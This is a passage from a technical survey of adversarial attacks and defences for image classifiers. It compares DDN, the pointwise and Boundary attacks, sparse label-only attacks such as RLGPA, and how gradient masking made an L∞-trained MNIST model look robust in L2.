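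Rony and colleagues kept γ at 0.05 even in runs of 1,000 rounds, where the formula would allow a value ten times smaller. The 900 extra rounds reduced the median perturbation by only about 1% on each dataset. A smaller γ might have reduced it further, but they report no test of this.

### Why cross-entropy works here

DDN uses cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner had called the worst of their seven objectives. One of two problems Rony and colleagues see with cross-entropy is that it has no upper limit, so it can overwhelm the distance term when the two are added. DDN avoids this because it doesn't add the loss to a distance or use the loss to set the radius.

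The other problem is that the gradient's size varies enormously. A trained network often gives the correct class a probability close to 1, where the loss is almost flat. As the image approaches the boundary, the loss grows by several orders of magnitude, so a step size that suits the end of the search is far too small at the start. DDN divides the gradient by its length, which makes every step exactly α long.

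A result from Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, makes clear what this division removes. They prove that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p(y | x) times the gradient of

log Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(Zⱼ) − Zᵧ

This is a smoothed, untargeted version of the logit difference. The factor 1 − p(y | x) is a single number for the whole image, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. In the toy classifier the factor is 0.198, and 0.198 · (−4, 2, −1) is the gradient (−0.79, 0.40, −0.20) that FGSM used. If A had a probability of 0.99999, the factor would be 0.00001, but both gradients become (−0.873, 0.436, −0.218) after normalisation.

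DDN therefore takes the same steps as it would with the smoothed logit difference. Carlini and Wagner's version depends on only one wrong class at a time, while the smoothed version includes all of them. The two differ by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes. Ding and colleagues preferred the smoothed version because the gradient of the original can jump when a different wrong class becomes the one with the highest logit.

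### Untargeted results

Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. They ran Carlini-Wagner with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. They also ran it with a limit of 100 steps, after tuning c and the learning rate separately for each dataset. They used the same DDN settings on all three datasets.

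The times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card. Rony and colleagues didn't time DeepFool, because their version processed images one by one on an ordinary processor.

| Images | Attack | Success | Median L2 size | Gradients | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 99.4% | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
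| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 99.8% | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
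| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 100% | 0.959 | 48 | 287 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |

DDN's median perturbation is 3% larger than that of the full Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, but 8% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 19% smaller on ImageNet. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took ten minutes and Carlini-Wagner took over 35 hours. A single gradient takes about as long to compute in both attacks, so DDN is faster because it needs fewer gradients.

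The 100-step version of Carlini-Wagner is the fairer test of the method, and DDN found smaller perturbations than it did on all three datasets. Rony and colleagues also tried splitting the 100 steps among four values of c. This lowered Carlini-Wagner's median to 0.154 on CIFAR-10 but gave worse results on the other two datasets.

DeepFool has the lowest median on ImageNet. It failed on 15 of the 1,000 photographs, but so few failures hardly affect a median, so DeepFool found a closer adversarial example on a typical photograph. Its advantage disappears in the averages over successful attempts, which are 0.380 for DeepFool and 0.383 for DDN with 100 steps. With 300 steps, DDN succeeded on every photograph and averaged 0.375. DeepFool therefore seems to do well on easy photographs and badly on hard ones.

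Rounding may also have put DDN at a disadvantage here. If a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.27 were spread evenly over the 268,203 values of such a photograph, each value would change by about 0.13 levels and rounding would erase the perturbation, so DDN has to find changes that survive rounding. Rony and colleagues mention rounding only for DDN, so DeepFool's distances may belong to images that no 8-bit file could store.

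The ImageNet comparison with Carlini-Wagner also has a weakness. When Rony and colleagues reran that attack, its untargeted perturbations averaged 0.47. Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for the same type of network, which is lower than DDN's best average of 0.36. They used different photographs, and they describe a slower procedure for finding the easiest class on ImageNet, which tries 100 random targets per image. DeepFool's average differed in the opposite direction, from 0.91 in Carlini and Wagner's paper to 0.38 in Rony and colleagues' tests. With discrepancies this large, the results are much better evidence that DDN is fast than that it finds smaller perturbations on ImageNet.

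### Targeted results

In the targeted tests, Rony and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and 100 random classes for each photograph. These are the average L2 sizes over all targets, and over the hardest target for each image:

| Attack | MNIST, all | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, hardest | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
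| Carlini-Wagner, full | 1.95 | 2.54 | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.98 | 2.60 | 0.293 | 0.417 | 1.03 | 1.71 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.95 | 2.53 | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.84 | 1.22 |

DDN with 1,000 steps matches Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and is slightly behind it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDN appears to be far ahead for the hardest targets, but Rony and colleagues took the Carlini-Wagner figures from the original paper instead of running that attack on their own photographs.

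The short version of Carlini-Wagner fails most clearly on hard targets. With 100 steps and a single c, it reached the hardest target for 31.7% of MNIST digits and 66.2% of photographs. In the same number of steps, DDN reached it for 100% of the digits and 99.5% of the photographs.

The methods from the DDN paper ranked first in untargeted attacks and third in targeted ones at the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers had no access to the models' weights. Rony and colleagues take this result as a sign that adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained substitute can transfer well.

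### Training on the closest adversarial examples

DDN is fast enough for adversarial training because it needs only a hundred gradients per batch of images. Mądry and colleagues train on the highest-loss perturbation within a size limit, whereas Rony and colleagues train on the closest adversarial example that DDN finds. If that example is further from the original image than a set maximum, they shorten the perturbation to that maximum. They aim to push the decision boundary a little further from each training image at every step.

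On CIFAR-10, they limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 1 and ran 100 rounds of DDN per training step. To save time, they first trained the network on unaltered images for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), then on adversarial examples for the final 30. The network classified 89.0% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues.

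They then attacked both models and an undefended network with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000 rounds of DDN. This is the robust accuracy at an L2 size of 0.5:

| Attack | Undefended | Mądry model | DDN-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 38.3% | 64.7% | 69.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| DDN | 0.1% | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| Smallest perturbation of the three | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |

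The DDN-trained model keeps an accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for the Mądry model. At an L2 size of 1, the accuracies are 39.9% and 24.4%. Rony and colleagues also reported that the DDN-trained model did better on MNIST.

DeepFool alone would have made the undefended network look 38% robust. The Carlini-Wagner and DDN results are within 0.2 percentage points of each other on every model, but the two attacks don't always succeed on the same images. On the Mądry model, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 0.5 for another 0.8% of the images, which DDN had missed.

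Much of the 11.5-point lead probably comes from the choice of distance measure. Rony and colleagues trained and tested their own model in L2. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the Mądry CIFAR-10 model among those trained for robustness in L∞, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255. No single value changes by more than 8 levels in such training, but the L2 test allows one value to change by 127 levels if nothing else changes.

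In Croce and Hein's tests, the DDN-trained model was less robust than another model trained for L2. That model, a ResNet-50 network by Engstrom and colleagues (2019) trained with the fixed-budget method, kept 69.24% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.5, while the DDN-trained model kept 66.44%. The two networks have different designs, so this doesn't show that training on the closest adversarial example is worse than training on the one with the highest loss, but it does remove the main evidence that training on the closest example is better.

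Ding and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train on the closest adversarial example. They prove that lowering the logit difference there moves the decision boundary away from the image, provided the training step is a suitable size. Lowering it at a fixed distance beyond the boundary may not have this effect, because the loss at that distance can fall while the boundary moves closer.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 by following 500 training images through two training runs, using 1,000 rounds of DDN to measure each image's distance to the boundary. After fixed-budget training with an L2 limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after their own training on the nearest examples. A limit of 2.5 is five times the size used in the tests above, so fixed-budget training with a smaller limit would probably have left fewer images that close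 to the boundary.

When Ding and colleagues replaced correctly classified images with their nearest adversarial examples in training, the loss around the images became so flat that the attack used in training had trouble finding the boundary. They fixed this by including ordinary images in the loss. Rony and colleagues use only adversarial images in their final 30 epochs, so their method might have the same problem, although the 200 epochs of ordinary training beforehand may protect against it.

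### What has overtaken the defence

The DDN-trained model's robustness held up when Croce and Hein retested it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its robust accuracy fell only from the reported 67.6% to 66.44%, while 13 of the 49 models in their main comparison lost more than ten percentage points. The three attacks that use gradients each gave a robust accuracy between 66.4% and 66.8% on their own.

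Newer models are much more robust, however. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has a collection of downloadable models that includes 20 CIFAR-10 models defended against L2 perturbations of size 0.5, and the DDN-trained model ranks 19th. The best, from Wang and colleagues (2023), keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack. That network is much larger, but Wang and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10, the same design as the DDN-trained model, and it keeps 83.68%, so size isn't the main reason for the gain. They added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the training data.

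### Where DDN doesn't work

DDN works only for L2. It shortens a perturbation by rescaling it, which would be useless for L0 because multiplying every change by 0.95 leaves the number of changed pixels the same. Rescaling would work for L∞, but the step would have to follow the gradient's signs, as in FGSM. Later attacks have adapted the method to other distance measures.

DDN also has no counterpart to the confidence margin κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. It starts shrinking the radius as soon as the label is wrong, so the adversarial example it returns is close to the decision boundary and fragile.

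DDN's most serious limit is that it needs usable gradients. It can normalise a tiny gradient but not one that the computer has rounded to zero, because a vector of zeros has no direction. Croce and Hein demonstrate the problem with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which has very large logits and a cross-entropy gradient whose entries are almost all exactly zero. Their improved version of PGD, using cross-entropy in L∞, reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while their ensemble of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. L∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it ignores the gradient's length as DDN does, but it was still ineffective against this model.

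Defensively distilled networks have large logits for a different reason, and an untargeted DDN attack on them would probably fail in the same way. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax restored the gradients in Croce and Hein's example, and an attacker could do the same before running DDN. Some defences instead add a processing step that has no derivative. Rony and colleagues note that earlier researchers broke such defences by using the real model in the forward pass and an approximate gradient in the backward pass. To do this, the attacker has to know that the gradients are the problem and find a suitable approximation.

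## The pointwise attack: removing noise pixel by pixel without gradients

Masked gradients don't affect the pointwise attack, because it uses only the model's predicted label. Schott and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to test a new MNIST classifier whose structure prevented them from computing gradients. The attack adds noise to an image until the label is wrong, then removes as much of the noise as it can while keeping the label wrong, aiming for a small L0 size.

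### From noise back to the image

The attack has three steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully white or fully black, and increase the amount until the model gives a wrong label.
2. Go through the changed pixels. Set each one back to its original value and ask the model for a label. If the label is still wrong, keep the original value. Otherwise, put the noisy value back.
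3. Repeat step 2 on the pixels that are still changed, until a whole pass restores none of them.

The attack starts from noise because a label doesn't show partial progress. Darkening pixel 1 of the toy image from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the gap from 1.4 to 0.2, but the label is A before and after. An attacker who starts from the original image and sees only labels can't tell this useful change from a useless one. When the attack starts from a misclassified image, each query shows whether it can remove a particular piece of noise and keep the image misclassified.

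One pass may not be enough, because the noise is random and some of it supports the correct label. Restoring a pixel with such noise pushes the image further into the wrong class, which may let the attack restore another pixel that it had to leave changed earlier.

Suppose the noise turns the toy image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) into (0, 1, 1). The gap is −1.4, so the label is B. The attacker sees only the labels in this table, not the gaps:

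| Pixel | Image tested | Gap | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 1, 1) | 1.0 | A | stays at 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5, 1) | −0.4 | B | back to 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5, 0.4) | −1.0 | B | back to 0.4 |

After three queries, only pixel 1 differs from the original. This is the L0 optimum, and a second pass is unnecessary because restoring pixel 1 would give the original image.

Like the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, the pointwise attack resets changed pixels to their original values one by one, but it chooses each pixel without a gradient and doesn't readjust the others. Every image it tests is therefore a mixture of original and noisy values.

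### A set that can't shrink by one pixel

When the attack stops, restoring any single changed pixel would bring back the correct label. The last pass tests each of them, so this holds for any classifier that always gives the same image the same label. A smaller set of changed pixels might still cause a misclassification.

Both the order of the tests and the starting noise can lead to a larger set of changed pixels. Suppose the noise had produced (0, 1, 0). If the attack tries restoring pixel 1 first, it gets (0.6, 1, 0), where the gap is zero and the label is still B, so it keeps the restored value. It then can't restore pixel 2, which would raise the gap to 1.0, or pixel 3, which would raise it to 0.4, so it stops with two changed pixels. If it had tried pixel 2 or pixel 3 first, it would have ended with only pixel 1 changed.

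If the noise had produced (0.6, 1, 0) directly, without changing pixel 1, no order would have helped, because the attack never changes a pixel that the noise didn't change.

In a linear classifier, the attack at least leaves no group of pixels that could be restored together. If restoring either of two pixels makes the gap positive, restoring both makes it larger. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where the effect of one pixel can depend on another, so two pixels that can't be restored separately may be restorable together.

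With 44 noisy pixels, there are 2⁴⁴ mixtures of original and noisy values, or about 18 trillion, which is too many to test. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer label-only attack, notes that finding the smallest set of changed pixels is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for every case.

Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times for their L0 results, presumably because of this dependence on chance. With the noise (0, 1, 0) and a random order, one run in three ends with two changed pixels, but the chance that all ten do is only about 1 in 59,000. Fresh noise in each run also gives the attack new pixels to choose from. But on a real network, the best set of pixels may be so rare that all ten runs miss it.

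### What the programs add

Schott and colleagues released the attack in Foolbox, a library of attack programs. Its documentation describes a step that their paper doesn't mention, a binary search between the noisy and original values of each changed pixel. This search is on by default and is controlled by the setting l2_binary_search. It makes the changes smaller, even if the number of changed pixels stays the same.

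In the toy classifier, the attack ended with pixel 1 at 0, an L2 change of 0.6. The binary search first tries 0.3, halfway to the original value, and gets label A. It then tries 0.15 and 0.225, which both give B. After ten queries, the pixel is within 0.001 of 0.25, the brightest value that still gives B, and the L2 change is about 0.35.

When several pixels still differ from the original image, the search moves the first one back until the image is almost on the decision boundary, so the others can move back only a little. The smallest L2 perturbation would instead divide the change among the pixels according to their influence on the label.

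MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* implements another version of the attack for Huawei's security library MindArmour. It tests the changed values in random order and starts again with a new order after every successful restoration. Once no more values can be restored, it runs a ten-step binary search on the values that are still changed.

Each round of this program restores at most one value, and the default limit is 1,000 rounds. That is enough for an MNIST digit, which has 784 values. A 299 by 299 colour photograph has 268,203 values, and if the noise has changed many thousands of them, the program can reach the limit while some could still be restored. In that case, even the guarantee about single pixels does not hold.

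Both programs also treat the three colour channels of a pixel as separate values, so restoring one channel may reduce L2 without reducing L0. This did not affect Schott and colleagues, who used greyscale digits.

The attack can't begin if no amount of noise changes the label. For example, if a model labelled all heavy noise as an 8, the attack would have no starting point for images of 8s. The older version of Foolbox documented in *Decision-based attacks* therefore lets the user supply a different misclassified image. For a targeted attack, this could be a real image of the target class, since random noise is unlikely to produce one particular label.

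### Counting the queries

Testing a pixel takes one query. Suppose the noise changes m pixels and k of them are still changed at the end. The attack uses the fewest queries, m + k, when the first pass restores every pixel it can and the second confirms that no more can be restored. It uses the most when each pass restores only one pixel, which takes roughly m²/2 queries when k is small.

On an ordinary MNIST network, the median number of changed pixels was 44 for salt-and-pepper noise alone and 9 for the pointwise attack. With those pixel counts, a run would need between 53 and 954 queries. MindArmour, which starts again after every success, would need about 73 queries on average if the same nine pixels could never be restored during the run.

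Finding the noise may take more queries than removing it. The older version of Foolbox tries up to 100 noise levels and repeats the search ten times, so it could use 1,000 queries before it restores the first pixel.

The number of queries grows quickly with the size of the image. Noise on 5% of the pixels in a 299 by 299 photograph changes about 4,500 pixels, so a single pass takes about 4,500 queries, or three times as many if the program tests each channel separately. A targeted attack that starts from another photograph must test nearly all 268,203 values.

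### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, which had succeeded on distilled networks, also uses only labels, but it tries to reduce the L2 distance to the original image. Each step combines a random move on a sphere around the original, which leaves the distance unchanged, with a short move towards the original. The attack keeps a step only if the label is still wrong.

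The moves towards the original bring the image up to the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary to reach points closer to the original. Foolbox starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 as the attack proceeds. It stops when the step towards the original falls below 10⁻⁷, or after 25,000 steps.

DDN can work with 100 steps because it uses the gradient to choose a direction, whereas the Boundary Attack has to find one by trial and error.

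The toy classifier shows how the two label-only attacks differ. From (0, 1, 1), the Boundary Attack would move towards (0.333, 0.633, 0.333), the nearest misclassified image in L2. That image differs from the original in all three pixels, and the perturbation has an L2 size of 0.306. The pointwise attack changes only one pixel, but its perturbation has an L2 size of 0.35 even after the binary search.

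The difference is much larger on real images. Changing nine pixels from black to white gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 3, and a binary search can't spread that change over the rest of the digit. On the ordinary MNIST network of Schott and colleagues, the median L2 size of the perturbations was 3.4 for the pointwise attack and 1.2 for the Boundary Attack. The pointwise attack's L2 result is therefore a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

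### Sparse attacks that use scores

Other gradient-free attacks that change only a few pixels use the model's score for each class as well as its label. On the toy classifier, a score-based attack could measure the gap falling from 1.4 to 0.2 when pixel 1 darkens to 0.3, so it can start from the original image and keep the changes that narrow the gap.

CornerSearch, from Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is a score-based attack of this kind. A few black or white pixels can stand out more than a faint change to the whole image, so Croce and Hein also limited how far a pixel's colour may move and kept the attack away from areas of uniform colour and from horizontal or vertical edges.

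Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, used random search, which proposes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. They argue that this suits L0 attacks because choosing a set of pixels is a combinatorial problem, which even gradient-based attacks handle badly. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the untargeted version outperformed every black-box and white-box attack they compared it with.

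Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *Brusleattack*, also use scores. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) summarises their attack as taking replacement pixels from a synthetic image and using Bayesian search to choose where to put them. Vo et al. report better results than Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries.

### Newer attacks that use only labels

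Zhou and colleagues compare their attack, RLGPA, only with other attacks that use only labels, because a score carries more information than a label. These are the pointwise attack and SparseEvo. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which records the pixels that are still changed and improves that selection with an evolutionary search.

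Zhou and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet photographs for each type of attack. These are the median shares of the image that were still changed when the queries ran out, for convolutional networks:

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
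| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

The pointwise attack did better than SparseEvo in both untargeted tests, even on large photographs. Its median on CIFAR-10 was about six pixels after both 200 and 500 queries, so the attack had probably finished on a typical image by 200. On ImageNet it was less consistent than SparseEvo, changing less than 1% of the pixels in 80% of the photographs, compared with 87.5% for SparseEvo.

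The attack fails in the targeted tests. On ImageNet, it had still changed about two thirds of a typical photograph after 20,000 queries. This is probably because a targeted attack starts with more changed pixels. It may have to undo differences across the whole photograph, one value at a time, whereas an untargeted attack can begin with sparse noise. Image size alone can't explain the failure, since the untargeted attack also worked on photographs.

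RLGPA deals with this by restoring values in groups. Each group normally contains 0.2% of the values that are still changed and takes one query to test, so a full pass takes about 500 queries, however large the image is. As the number of changed values falls, the attack forms new, smaller groups. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, chooses the group size and the order in which to test the groups.

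RLGPA's regrouping seems to matter more than its learning. On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, its median L0 size was 24.5 values, counting colour channels separately. The median rose to 128 when Zhou and colleagues kept the groups fixed. It was 25.5, not a statistically significant difference from 24.5, when they replaced the neural network's choices with a fixed rule that starts with the groups whose values have the best record in earlier tests.

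Grouping helps only while many values still differ from the original image. Once 250 or fewer remain, each group contains a single value, so RLGPA tests them one at a time, as the pointwise attack does from the start.

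## An MNIST model that looked robust until other attacks and distances were tried

In 2018, the most successful defence on MNIST was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on L∞ PGD examples. Schott and colleagues attacked it under three distance measures and found that changing four pixels was enough to fool it on a typical digit, compared with nine for an undefended network. In L2, the network looked robust against gradient-based attacks, but an attack that used only its predicted labels found much closer adversarial examples.

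### The claim in L∞

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on digits altered by 40 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The network labelled 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Their strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. The accuracy of a network of the same design without this training fell to 6.4% under FGSM.

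*mnist challenge* (2017) released the model's weights and invited others to attack the model. By the time of Schott and colleagues' study, the best outside attack had lowered its accuracy only to 88.79%.

The L∞ result also held up in that study, where the model kept 88% accuracy against all the L∞ attacks combined. But the limit of 0.3 favours the model. Its median adversarial distance was 0.34, so raising the limit by just 0.04 cut accuracy from 88% to 50%. Other training methods have since done better in L∞. The most resistant MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%.

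Mądry and colleagues also claimed, on weaker evidence, that the model kept quite good accuracy against attacks with an L2 limit, even at a size of 4.5, where the altered digits might confuse a person. They had not trained the model against L2 attacks, and they tested this claim only with PGD.

### Six models and three distances

Schott and colleagues compared the Mądry model with five others. Two were ordinary convolutional networks, one of which first rounded every pixel to black or white. A third gave each digit the label of the most similar training image. The last two were versions of the researchers' own defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS). The binary version also rounded the pixels.

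The evaluation included eleven kinds of attack in L2, nine in L∞ and two in L0. Some used the model's gradients, and others estimated gradients numerically by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the effect on the model's scores. The rest used adversarial examples transferred from another network, only the model's predicted labels, or the structure of ABS.

These are the results for the smallest perturbations found in each distance, with the median adversarial distance first and robust accuracy second:

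| Model | L0, 12 pixels | L2, size 1.5 | L∞, size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Most similar training image | 10 / 34% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% |
| Mądry model | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| Binary ABS | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |
| ABS | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |

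Rounding explains much of what looks like L∞ robustness on MNIST. Most pixels are almost completely black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the halfway point. The network with rounded inputs reached the same median L∞ distance as the Mądry model without any adversarial training. The Mądry model still led by 24 percentage points at 0.3, the limit it was trained for, so Schott and colleagues understate its advantage when they conclude that it is not much better than simple rounding.

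### Four pixels

Under the L0 distance, the Mądry model was the weakest of the six. The pointwise attack fooled it on every digit with at most 12 changed pixels. The ordinary network kept 19% accuracy at the same limit.

The only other L0 attack was salt-and-pepper noise. Against this attack alone, the Mądry model's accuracy was 56% and the ordinary network's was 91%. The Mądry model ranked last even on this crude test, but the test greatly overstated the accuracy of both.

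The L0 weakness is consistent with the L∞ result. Training changed each pixel by at most 0.3, so the network was never trained on images in which an attack had turned a black pixel white.

### Boundary Attack against gradients in L2

The L2 results are more surprising, because the verdict depended on the attack as well as the distance. This is the accuracy at a size of 1.5:

| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary network | Mądry model |
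|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, L2 version | Gradients | 13% | 88% |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 18% | 91% |
| BIM, L2 version | Estimated gradients | 37% | 88% |
| Transfer | Gradients of another network | 14% | 94% |
| Pointwise | Labels | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 21% | 37% |
| All L2 attacks | | 8% | 35% |

BIM found adversarial examples for the Mądry model at a median distance of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack found them at 1.4. On the ordinary network, the two attacks had similar medians of 1.1 and 1.2. Transferred examples had revealed the weakness of defensive distillation, but they were even less effective than BIM against the Mądry model.

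The pointwise attack also beat every gradient-based attack on the Mądry model on L2 distance, although it isn't designed to minimise it. Its median L2 distance was 1.9, slightly less than the distance of 2 produced by turning four pixels from black to white.

L∞ training seems to have made the Mądry model slightly more robust to L2 perturbations, though far less than gradient-based attacks suggested. At an L2 distance of 1.5, the model kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. These figures, from Schott and colleagues, don't quite support their statement that L2 perturbations for the Mądry model are as small as for undefended networks.

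### The same defence in the DDN paper

Rony and colleagues also tested a published Mądry model in L2, using only attacks that need gradients. They compared it with an undefended network and with one they had trained on DDN examples of size up to 2.4. This is the accuracy at 1.5:

| Attack | Undefended | Mądry model | DDN-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.1% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
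| DDN, 1,000 steps | 45.2% | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Smallest perturbation of the three | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |

Carlini-Wagner and DDN did much better against the Mądry model than BIM did, but their combined result is still 32 percentage points above the other study's 35%.

It is unclear whether Schott and colleagues attacked the same network as Rony and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues trained two models for their challenge, one public and one secret, which differed only in their random starting weights. They released the secret one in October 2017. Schott and colleagues took their model from the challenge page and report 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits. Rony and colleagues cite only the Mądry group's general code collection and report 98.53%.

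The test images may differ too. Rony and colleagues used the first 1,000 test digits in their main attack experiments, and the undefended row repeats those results. Schott and colleagues don't state how many digits they used. A different sample could shift the accuracy by a few points, but is very unlikely to shift it by 32. Different weights are a more plausible explanation, because the training controlled only L∞ robustness, and L2 robustness might vary between runs.

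Comparisons within one study avoid this problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own network with Mądry and colleagues' design and method, then ran every attack on 1,000 test digits. They used limits of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, where the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. For each distance, they used at least one attack with gradients and one that sees only labels:

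| Distance | Attack | Uses gradients | Undefended | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | PGD | Yes | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| L∞ | Boundary Attack++ | No | 13.0% | 98.5% |
| L2 | PGD | Yes | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | No | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| L1 | SLIDE | Yes | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1 | Pointwise | No | 72.1% | 15.0% |

The gradient-based attack was stronger in every distance on the undefended network, but only in L∞ on the L∞-trained network. Carlini-Wagner left accuracy at 78.4% in L2, about the same as PGD, so the failure isn't specific to PGD. Gradients were therefore misleading on this type of model, even with the weights and test images held fixed.

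### Why the gradients misled

Mądry and colleagues had already noticed something odd in the first layer of their model. It has 32 filters, but only three do much, and each of those three looks at a single pixel. Tramèr and Boneh show that these filters act as thresholds. For a pixel of brightness x, the output has the form

max(0, a · (x − 0.3)) or max(0, a · (x − 0.7))

where a is a positive constant. In the secret model, one of the filters is roughly max(0, 1.34 · (x − 0.3)). It gives 0 for a black pixel, still 0 at a brightness of 0.3, and 0.94 for a white pixel.

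An L∞ attack with a limit of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above this threshold or lower a white pixel below 0.7. The filters therefore stay as they were, and the loss is flat but smooth. PGD can search such a surface effectively, and it finds few adversarial examples because few exist within the limit.

An L2 attack can push only a few pixels across the threshold. With a limit of 1.5, it can raise at most 25 black pixels to 0.3, because 25 × 0.3² = 1.5². The attack has to select those pixels carefully, but the gradient doesn't help because the threshold filters have zero slope at a black pixel. The remaining gradient comes from the other filters, which hardly affect the result once a threshold filter becomes active.

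Because the Boundary and pointwise attacks start from misclassified images, they don't require knowing in advance which black pixels to brighten. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two digits and found that it rose in steps. For both digits, the label-only attack had found an adversarial example in a direction at right angles to the one PGD had searched.

Other researchers had earlier attributed this to the L∞-trained model's very small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would also hinder L∞ attacks, which work well. The DDN result also suggests that small gradients are not the explanation, since DDN ignores the gradient's length but still left the model with 69.9% accuracy.

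The threshold explanation may also explain why DDN got better results than BIM. DDN may activate threshold filters on its way out to a misclassified image, and their gradients may become useful on the way back, though neither team tested this.

Other evidence supports the idea that gradients can work from a better starting point. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) presents a gradient-based attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On a Mądry MNIST model, its median L2 distance was 1.15, smaller than the 1.4 from all of Schott and colleagues' L2 attacks combined. The Carlini-Wagner distance was 3.24 in the same tests but 2.11 in Rony and colleagues' tests, so the result of even a single attack on this defence depends heavily on the settings or the weights.

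Rony and colleagues did not test their DDN-trained model with a label-only attack, so its 87.2% figure calls for some caution. Tramèr and Boneh's results are mildly reassuring. At a perturbation size of 2, their network trained on L2 PGD examples kept 81.7% accuracy under the Boundary Attack and 74.7% under PGD, so training directly in L2 had not hidden the gradients.

Robustness under one distance also doesn't always carry over to another. That L2-trained network had working gradients, but its L∞ accuracy was only 0.4%.

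### Analysis by synthesis

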